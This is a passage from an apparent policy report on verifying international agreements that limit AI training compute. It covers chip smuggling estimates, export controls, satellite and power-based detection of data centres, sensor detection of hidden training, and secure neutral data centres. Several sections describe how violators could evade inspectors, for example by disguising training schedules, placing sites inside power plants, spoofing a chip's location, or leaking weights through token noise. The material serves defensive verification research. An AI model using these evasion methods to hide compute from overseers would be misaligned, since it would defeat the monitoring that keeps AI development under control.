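The count is much less certain after chips are sold. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They attribute the rest to China (1.1 million) and to smaller companies and unknown owners (3.4 million). They expect that more work would trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A secret data centre with 1% of those chips could complete the 3 × 10^25 FLOP run above in 90 days.

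The figure of a million is very rough because it is the difference between two uncertain totals. Epoch AI found in April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of "other" owners. The error had inflated that category by around a million H100-equivalents, which is 5% of the world total and as large as the entire estimate of missing chips.

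Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of frontier data centres covers only the largest and most visible sites and accounts for 15% of the chips. Ownership does not reveal who is using a chip either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on.

Smuggling has the most detailed estimates. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is undocumented smuggling. An earlier study by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024,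 with a median of 140,000. Both studies extrapolated from known cases, so their results depend on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total in two ways. One analyst added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and arrived at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague then estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need for its work and got 2.8 million. The agreement is only a rough check, because the second analyst already knew the first answer and admitted to a good deal of guesswork.

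Smuggled chips are missing from the exporter's records, but the Chinese government may know where many of them are and could declare them under a treaty. It would then have to admit that Chinese companies had bought chips in breach of American law. China's own policy also discourages such purchases, although the authorities often ignore them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Negotiators who wanted a full declaration would probably have to offer an amnesty for chips acquired before the agreement.

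### What export controls add and take away

American export controls produce much of the available information about chips. They also give buyers a reason to hide them.

Chinese companies got around the controls by renting time on chips in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries, which became leading importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The United States had little basis for stopping this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, had advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export, because the supplier sent the customer no goods, software or technology.

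BIS reversed this position in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another listed country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. At 40% of full speed, 750 of the chips in the example would reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days. A customer could therefore rent slightly less than the limit and still complete a run that MIRI's draft treaty would ban.

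National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes several ways the rule adds to visibility. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including their indirect owners, and treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. A data centre that begins to serve a restricted customer after receiving its chips needs a licence at that point. Those already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, if they want to continue. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence too, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. In that case, the exporter must instead file monthly reports listing the product, quantity, destination and end user. These reports resemble the declarations a treaty would need. Malaysia has separately said data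 centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The new rule may undo some of these gains. A company that rents chips legally leaves contracts and invoices that an auditor can read, and legal renting gave companies less reason to smuggle. If the rule makes renting difficult, demand may shift towards smuggled or Chinese chips, which are both harder for outsiders to count.

The information also belongs only to the US government, which could use it to catch smugglers. China cannot check it and has little reason to help improve it. China's Commerce Ministry responded to the latest US curbs by threatening countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A chip-counting agreement would work better if both governments could see the same register, but the purpose of export controls is to keep chips away from China.

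### What each method can show

Wasil and colleagues surveyed ten ways of detecting secret data centres or forbidden training and grouped them by the cooperation each requires. National technical means, such as satellites and customs records, do not require the suspected state's consent. Other methods require that state to admit inspectors, and a few require chip manufacturers to change their products. The table covers the eight methods that help to find or count chips. It omits inspections of AI developers and chips that report their own misuse, because these mainly concern how people use the chips.

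| Method | What it can show | Access required | How a violator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Cooling equipment, waste heat and construction | None for satellites, airspace for aircraft | Build underground or release the heat into a large body of water |
| Energy data | Large, steady use of electricity | Grid records, from the utility or through espionage | Put the site inside a power station |
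| Customs records | Unexplained movements of chips and servers | Trade data, at best from both countries | Use domestic or older chips |
| Financial records | Payments for hardware and the people behind them | Cooperation from banks | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | The location and purpose of a secret site | A willing insider and a safe way to report | Keep the staff small and isolated |
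| Factory inspections | How many chips a plant can make, and of what kind | The host state's permission | Build a second, secret plant |
| Data-centre inspections | The number, type and serial numbers of chips on site | The host state's permission | Remove hardware before the visit |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where each chip is | Cooperation from manufacturers, and secure hardware | Make another machine answer for the chip |

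A comparison of customs data shows what the national methods can do. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the pattern as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The comparison needed no inspectors or spies, but it cannot show which chips were in the servers or where they went next.

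Individual shipping records are more detailed but cover far less of the trade. C4ADS, an American non-profit, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that it believes passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* puts their combined value at about $13.4 million, which is less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. Some of the records C4ADS examined gave no weight or insurance cost and declared suspiciously round values, signs that investigators could look for elsewhere.

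Financial records can connect a shipment to its buyer. In October 2025, a Houston businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling offences involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that investigators traced more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Foreign investigators would not have such records if a government paid for its own chips through its own banks.

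Insiders may be the best source on a secret site, as they were for the Soviet biological weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying them, and cite a US financial regulator that gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties resulting from their information. In one case, three people shared $83 million. A state might stop its engineers from contacting anyone abroad, so Wasil and colleagues also propose regular in-person interviews. An engineer unwilling to approach a foreign agency might still answer a direct question.

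Inspectors can count chips precisely if the chips they are shown are real. American prosecutors allege that one smuggling group used replica servers to deceive inspectors. Checking serial numbers against factory records would make this harder, as would tamper-evident seals like those the IAEA puts on nuclear material. Staffing is a more basic constraint. *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* describes a congressional hearing at which one member said that BIS had only 11 officers checking the use of American exports overseas.

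Location checks would reduce the need for visits. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with its own secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers could narrow the location to a region, though not to a building. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot speed one up. The weak point is the key, because a well-resourced attacker could extract it from a present-day chip and have another machine reply from somewhere else, as MIRI's *Summary* warns.

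### When several methods fail together

Wasil and colleagues compare combining methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. Suppose that satellites, energy data, customs records and whistleblowers each have a 30% chance of exposing a secret site within a year. This number is only illustrative, because nobody has measured these chances. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one finds the site is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%.

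Treating the four methods as independent is a strong assumption. A state could put its chips inside a working steel plant, where the heat, electricity use and deliveries of heavy equipment would all have an innocent explanation. In the worst case, whatever hides the chips from one method hides them from all four, so the chance of discovery stays at about 30%, the same as with a single method.

Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the violator has a deception good enough to defeat all four methods. For each method to keep its overall 30% chance, it must work 60% of the time when there is no such deception. Together they then find the site with a probability of:

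0.5 × (1 − 0.4^4) ≈ 49%

Adding a fifth method of the same kind would barely help, since the total cannot exceed 50% while the deception works against every method. A method that the deception does not affect would be a better addition. An electrician at the steel plant, for example, would know what was in the building. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, but a site with its own generator inside a large factory could defeat both.

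Time matters too. If the 76% chance is spread evenly over the year, it is only about 11% in any one month.

### How small a site outsiders can find

The main published evidence on finding a data centre from above comes from a classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It found every facility in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough to power 10,000 H100s. It missed all four smaller ones, which used 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

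Cooling explains most of the difference. A 10-megawatt facility fits in about 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, and very few American commercial buildings of that size have a cooling tower. The cooling equipment at smaller facilities looks ordinary. The last column of the table shows how long each site would take to reach 10^24 FLOP at the speed of the example's chips.

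| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on an oddly small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Under 10 months |

A site with 1,000 chips could break MIRI's proposed limit within a month and is small enough for Clymer's classifier to miss. Several such sites could also share a training run, and MIRI expects that close monitoring of large data centres would encourage violators to find ways to do this.

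Small sites are also hard to find through power records. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts. A team visiting 500 a year would need less than three years for the first group but at least 20 for the second, and would still cover only known data centres. Other sites can resemble data centres in power records, because cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. The United States alone has at least 137 large mining sites.

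Four missed facilities are a very small sample, and nobody had tried to hide the sites from Clymer's classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better than open research, but a state that buries its data centre and generates its own power would make their work much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors might confirm a suspicion about an underground site, but they would have to be nearby, so they are of little use for searching a country.

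### Where control fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a hardware agreement into three sub-problems. Members have to prevent uncontrolled acquisition, so that every new chip goes to a monitored site. They have to find capacity outside the regime, meaning existing chips that nobody declared. And they have to prevent escape from the regime, meaning forbidden work at a monitored site. For each sub-problem, Koopmanschap and Barten ask how well the available measures would work as the number of chips needed for a violation fell.

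They expect controls on acquisition to hold up well, because members could track each chip from the factory and, as a last resort, halt production at the few plants that make them. Lower thresholds would eventually make secret factories practical, but a factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Measures to prevent escape are also fairly robust, because inspectors would know where the chips were and could have the power cut off if they could not determine what the chips were doing.

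Of the three tasks, finding hidden capacity fails first. The other two concern chips already known to exist, while hidden sites become harder to find as they get smaller. A smaller site uses less power, employs fewer people who might talk, and generates fewer permits and sales records. MIRI's draft treaty requires monitoring above 16 H100s, but the evidence for detection from outside only covers sites with around 10,000 or more, over 600 times that threshold. For sites between those sizes, the draft would depend on honest declarations, informers and good records of who bought what.

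This ranking covers only technical feasibility, not politics. Control of acquisition has already failed on a large scale, if Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is roughly correct. That smuggling happened without the regime Koopmanschap and Barten propose, since no government yet tracks every chip from the factory. But their regime ultimately relies on halting the world's chip production, so it needs more political support than export controls have ever had.

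The two problems are connected. If members controlled all new chips from the day an agreement began, they would have to search only for existing chips, which would gradually wear out or become obsolete. If some new chips escaped control, members would have to keep searching indefinitely. MIRI therefore recommends tracking chips rather than data centres. Every chip sold without a record before an agreement adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to find, so governments that might eventually want a limit have a reason to start registering chips now.

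## Checking what declared chips are used for

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and one member has declared a data centre with 10,000 AI chips. The operator says it uses the chips to answer customers' questions and train a few small models. Inspectors can count the chips, but at the speed assumed in the earlier examples, those chips could finish a forbidden run in three days. The inspectors need evidence that the declared work happened and that it took up nearly all the chips' time.

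In 90 days the site can perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors account for 95% of this, the remaining 5% is about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is enough for a forbidden run. To rule one out, they would have to account for about 97% of the site's capacity over 90 days and more than 99% over a year. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a forbidden run would take the whole site over nine months. A low threshold therefore requires much more accurate checks at declared sites, as well as better searches for hidden ones.

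### Re-running samples of the work

Much of the later research builds on a scheme Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software built into each chip would periodically take a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and store a hash of it, so that any later change to the snapshot could be detected. The developer would keep a training record containing the program, the data and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors would read the hashes from a sample of chips and ask the developer to show where in the record each snapshot belonged. They would then re-run short stretches of the training to check that each saved copy led to the next. A developer that had trained a secret model would have snapshots it could not place in the record.

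Re-running everything would take as much compute as the original work, so inspectors would check a random sample. If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspectors make k checks, then:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^k

In the example, a forbidden run would take up about 3% of the site's work over 90 days. If the operator falsified 3% of its records to hide the run, 100 checks would have about a 96% chance of finding a false one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that reaching the same chance takes 3,200 checks when only one record in a thousand is false. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre, but the formula assumes that a check always detects a false record and that the operator cannot predict which records the inspectors will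 choose.

Shavit's scheme also needs chips that keep accurate logs even when their owner wants to falsify them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the tamper-resistant connections and trustworthy monitoring software for this do not yet exist. Mathematical proofs that a computation took place would avoid some of the re-running, but proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation, and an operator can pass some proofs of inference with little compute by using a "hollow" model that does not do the real work. Even a perfect proof that the declared work ran would not rule out other, undeclared work.

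Re-running a workload to check it has become easier. Chips round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so an honest repeat can differ slightly from the original. If inspectors tolerate small differences, a dishonest operator can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems can already repeat inference exactly if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that does this for a large commercial model, supposedly with little loss of speed. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), the engineering company Amodo Design is developing a commercial version of the method that re-runs parts of a workload and compares the outputs.

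### How the rule determines the method

How much inspectors need to know about what a chip is doing depends on the treaty's goal. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) work out what three goals that a treaty might set would require. Locating AI chips requires no knowledge of their work. Showing that no large training run is under way requires enough knowledge to tell such a run from other work. Certifying the results of a model evaluation requires inspectors to identify a particular model and test it.

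To check compliance with the rule against large training runs, inspectors would first locate the chips and exclude sites too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could together complete a large run, so the size cutoff would have to be low. At the remaining sites, operators would keep a register of what their chips did. Once inspectors had confirmed enough of the register, the operator could argue that the unconfirmed chip-hours were too few for a prohibited run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

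They also propose a cheaper method that makes forbidden training impractical. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates, while chips that run a model to answer questions send out only text. Inspectors could therefore let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but restrict the group's outside connection.

A rough calculation shows why this might work. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and that each token takes up about 200 bytes, including its packaging. A group of 128 chips would then need to send about 51 megabytes a second. At that speed, one full set of updates for a model with 200 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would be 400 gigabytes and take more than two hours to send. An ordinary training run would exchange updates thousands of times in that period.

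Developers could compress the updates or send them less often, so the limit would need regular review. The limit also doesn't stop a single group of chips from training a model alone. A group of 128 chips as fast as those in the example would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months. Limits on connections therefore work better for a treaty that bans only the very largest runs than for one with a threshold as low as MIRI's.

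### Physical access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they studied would need years of research, but they still think governments could verify many agreements soon, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, until there is a secure way to verify a chip's location remotely, inspectors can visit the data centre, count the hardware and install cameras to make sure none of it leaves. Inspectors could similarly verify limits on connections by checking the cables, without reading any code.

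*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise rates on-site inspection as possible now, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Miles Brundage and colleagues have proposed four levels of assurance for AI auditing. The highest would combine short-notice visits, continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample chips, and they consider it not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

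Giving inspectors access is a better substitute for some technologies than for others. To learn what chips are computing, inspectors would need access to the operator's code, which many governments would refuse. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to record how the chips behave while doing known work. Inspectors could then use the recordings to interpret later measurements. The trade-off between transparency and security therefore depends on when governments want an agreement. Those that want one next year must admit more inspectors to more sensitive places than those that can wait for better equipment.

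### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways, or "layers", to verify rules on large-scale AI. It draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. The report is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main difficulty |
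|---|---|---|---|
| Chips: built-in security features | The chip keeps a protected log of its work for confidential analysis | Some features are already common, but not secure enough | States may distrust the manufacturer, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Attached devices: network taps | A device copies data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | Needs suitable devices and a way to analyse the data | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
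| Attached devices: analogue sensors | Power meters and similar sensors show whether the declared work adds up to the total | Needs sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better models of power use | Needs a separate trusted cluster to re-run work |
| Personnel: whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
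| Personnel: interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| Personnel: national intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Already in use for other treaties | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues designed each layer so that a full version could verify compliance on its own. Suppose an operator trains a forbidden model on declared chips, and a hidden flaw in the chips keeps the work out of their logs. The chips still have to exchange updates, so a network tap would record traffic that doesn't match any declared job. If the operator disguises the traffic, the training still uses electricity and chip time, and sensors may detect more of both than the declared work requires. If the operator also evades the sensors, some of its engineers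 will still know what the chips are doing.

Some of these layers could fail together. Analysts would need a trusted computing cluster to interpret data from both the network taps and the sensors, so a flaw in that cluster could disable both layers. A government that confined a secret project to a few loyal staff would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, and such a project may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research. Baker and colleagues also expect that operators will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement that started now would therefore rely mainly on the three personnel layers.

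Built-in chip security also faces a political obstacle. A state would have to believe that a rival's chip did only what its manufacturer claimed, but Harack and colleagues report that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China has already objected to American plans for such features. Free Times traces China's scepticism to 2025, when Nvidia was rebuked after American lawmakers suggested tracking chips and disabling them remotely. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of a verification tool that can also punish, such as one that switches off chips. This would help only if China believed that the approval mechanism had no hidden override.

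Lucid Computing, a company with about 50 staff, is developing software that runs in a protected area of the chip. Free Times reports that the software would give outsiders a yes-or-no answer about whether the chip is running a particular model or training one. It depends on the data centre owner's cooperation, so for now it seems better suited to checking a willing company than a suspicious state.

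### What sensors detected in 2026

In 2026, researchers tested several ways of recognising training from physical measurements. These methods work because training repeats a series of stages, and a chip's electricity use changes at each one. The chip processes some data, works out how to correct the model and then updates the weights. A chip doing inference never performs the last two stages.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip running 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A computer program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They then disguised the training in four ways and tested the program on each disguise without training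 it on that disguise. It detected at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88% for the fourth, which hid small updates among ordinary inference. Adding a rule based on the brief drop in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an operator that used them would need more chips or more time.

The chip's own counters are a cheaper source of data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that detects training from nine of them, including temperature, memory use and power, which Nvidia chips can report once a second without slowing down. The program was correct about 98% of the time overall but caught only 43% of training in the hardest case. A more basic weakness is that the operator's own software reads the counters and could report false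 values. An external probe avoids this problem, but inspectors have to install it and protect it from tampering.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of signal, but his program learned what the declared work looked like and flagged anything else, rather than looking for training. It therefore needed no examples of forbidden work. On one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

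The check depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left a permitted activity out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly, so inspectors would know that something was wrong. But when training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed the best-hidden training, so a lack of alarms is not evidence of compliance. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several days and test the monitor with known training that closely resembles permitted work.

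If each of 10,000 chips in a large data centre raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips or accept a less sensitive monitor. Kimpson's declared work consisted of a few activities using one model with only 168 million parameters. A commercial operator changes its models and software often, and each change might require a new recording.

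A meter on the electricity supply of a whole building would produce far fewer readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Thousands of chips working on one training run pause together about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. Their program follows this cycle as it speeds up and slows down. In five-minute samples, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the samples that contained only declared inference. An ordinary meter that takes two readings a second would be fast enough.

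Of the eight disguises tested, only a very irregular training schedule worked against the program. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but the program still caught at least 87% of the runs over a full day. In small-scale experiments, an operator using this disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. These results look better than those from single chips, but they are weaker evidence because the electricity data came from a mathematical model. The program also detects a regular cycle, not training itself, so other machinery with a similar cycle would set it off.

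### Measuring hidden work by its energy use

A power meter might also show how much computing took place, whatever its purpose. Kimpson, Baker and Graham derive a limit on what an operator could hide in this way:

most hidden operations = (most energy honest work could use − least energy it could use) ÷ least energy per hidden operation

Suppose the declared work, including cooling and other overheads, could use anywhere from 100 to 130 megawatt-hours. An operator that does it with 100 can use the other 30 for secret work, and the total will still fall within the expected range. The uncertainty is large because the energy needed for an operation depends on the numbers involved, the format they are stored in and the chip's voltage.

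Kimpson and colleagues used measurements from Nvidia's older A100 chips and found that a power meter alone gives very little assurance. In the worst case, it could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a simpler format that the chip processes faster. The researchers constructed one schedule that hid at least 41%. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and other strict rules applied, the worst-case figure fell to 5.9%.

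Even a 5.9% margin is too large for a low threshold. At full speed, the 10,000-chip site could perform about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, and 5.9% of that is 4.6 × 10^24, more than four times the limit in the example. The same margin would be acceptable under a limit of 10^26 FLOP. Energy measurements can therefore support compute accounting under a high threshold, but under a low one inspectors would also need network taps or trustworthy logs.

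### Keeping weights, data and military work secret

Inspectors who re-run a company's training need its data and weights, which a rival would want to steal. Sensor recordings can be sensitive too. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks. A detailed recording of a chip's electricity use might therefore help an inspector's government copy the model.

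Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors receive only hashes at first. As the data centre runs, its equipment calculates hashes of the programs, weights and data, and the operator keeps the originals. For each job being checked, the operator sends the originals to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there check that the originals match the hashes, re-run the job and report only whether it complied. The operator cannot substitute different data afterwards, and the inspectors never see the weights.

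The hashes could come from the chips or from the network. Some leading chips already support confidential computing, which uses encryption to hide data from the chip's owner while an agreed program processes it. Using the chips is the quicker option, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that this protection is probably not secure against every method a state could use.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device for the network option. It would sit between the data centre and the outside world, hash everything that passed through and remove places in the traffic where an operator could hide messages. Each side would supply some of the device's processors and use optical splitters to watch what the other side's processors sent, so neither would have to trust a chip the other had made. The researchers estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small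 team of engineers for a few months, but the complete device still needs testing.

The device is meant to keep the results of hidden training from leaving the building. It would not detect the training itself, and it would keep the results in only if inspectors were sure that the building had no other connection. An operator might also hide information in a model's ordinary answers. If inspectors have to tolerate small differences when they re-run the work, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-running would prevent most of this leakage, so the progress on repeatable inference matters for secrecy as well as accuracy.

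The neutral data centre is another unsolved problem. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that existing technology is good enough to build sites that protect AI models from the most capable states. The sites it describes have few connections, fixed software and tightly restricted entry, and they run models but do not train them. A neutral centre would also have to re-run training, and it would need protection from the same states that built it. Its location would matter too, because the host government could seize the building and its contents if the agreement collapsed.

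Military work is the hardest to inspect because even basic facts about it may be sensitive. A sudden increase in an army's use of compute could reveal that it was preparing an operation. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspecting the data centres does not expose the equipment. They also suggest research into data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine before the army moved them to an undisclosed place. Monitoring devices would then have to keep reporting without revealing their location. Delaying the reports would protect current operations but also delay the discovery of a violation.

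Governments will have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The two sides could not agree, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The article warns that better AI will help inspectors find violations but also infer secrets from the same data. Recordings that seem harmless today could therefore become sensitive later, which is a good reason to store them in the neutral centre and delete them after a fixed period.

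### Certifying a model evaluation

In an evaluation, the developer wants to keep its model weights secret, and the evaluator wants to keep its questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train the model to give the right answers. Confidential computing can protect both. The two sides first review the program that will run the test. The developer then loads the encrypted model, the evaluator loads the encrypted questions, and the program releases only the result.

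Inspectors must also check that the model they test is the one the developer uses. A developer could submit a weak model for testing and offer customers a stronger one. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the evaluated code and weights match those used in training or deployment. The parties could do this by comparing hashes. Any further training would change the weights and therefore the hash, so the treaty would have to specify which changes required another test. If every small correction required one, developers would have a reason to delay safety improvements.

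Harack and colleagues expect simple versions of these techniques to be available soon, although current chips may not be secure enough to resist attacks by a state. Secure hardware cannot make up for a poor test, so they also suggest checking that an evaluator's secret questions measure what the evaluator claims, though they accept that this check could never be perfect.

### How long preparation would take

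The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues is the broadest attempt to judge which agreements states could verify, and when. It makes four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres will matter too.
- Algorithms may improve rapidly, so a given amount of compute will yield much more capability.
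- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

A plan that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions. The report finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, though some would require major investment in equipment. It identifies mobile weapons as the main exception. It also finds that research and policy changes made now would reduce the cost and security risks of later agreements.

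| Kind of agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing knowledge or chips | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

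Preparation time depends mainly on the equipment. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install attached devices in as little as several months of focused work, partly because these devices do not need the most advanced chips. New security features inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one kind of secure processor, which would monitor an AI chip from beside it, could be ready to fit to existing chips in less than two years.

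The estimate of several months looks optimistic. In 2026, a year after the Oxford report, the published work on attached devices consisted of tests on single chips, simulations and the design for a network device. But the estimate assumed a serious effort by governments, which has not begun. Free Times reports that the US government considers verification tools too immature to support a treaty. The preparation period will never start if governments wait for proven tools before negotiating and nobody funds the work to prove them until negotiations begin.

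The two reports seem to disagree about what is possible now. Harack and colleagues say that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, while Scher and Thiergart think many agreements are feasible even at short notice. Much of the difference comes from how much intrusion they expect states to accept. The Oxford plans have to protect the most sensitive uses of AI, so they depend on equipment that is not yet ready. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and would have inspectors enter data centres in the meantime. An agreement could combine the two approaches. It could start with visits, cameras and limits on connections at commercial sites, then extend the rules to military sites once the neutral data centre and the attached devices had passed hostile testing.

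## How quickly a violation must be detected

Inspectors who discover a forbidden AI project after it has succeeded can do little except confirm that the agreement has failed. Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model largely avoids this problem by assuming that a state can react before its rival has armed very much. Designers of an AI agreement cannot assume this, so they need to know how long a violation takes to succeed and whether that time changes while the agreement is in force.

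### Breakout time in nuclear arms control

In nuclear policy, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* puts the amount at about 27 kilograms of uranium enriched to more than 90%. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* notes that every country has a breakout time. An agreement can therefore lengthen it but not eliminate it.

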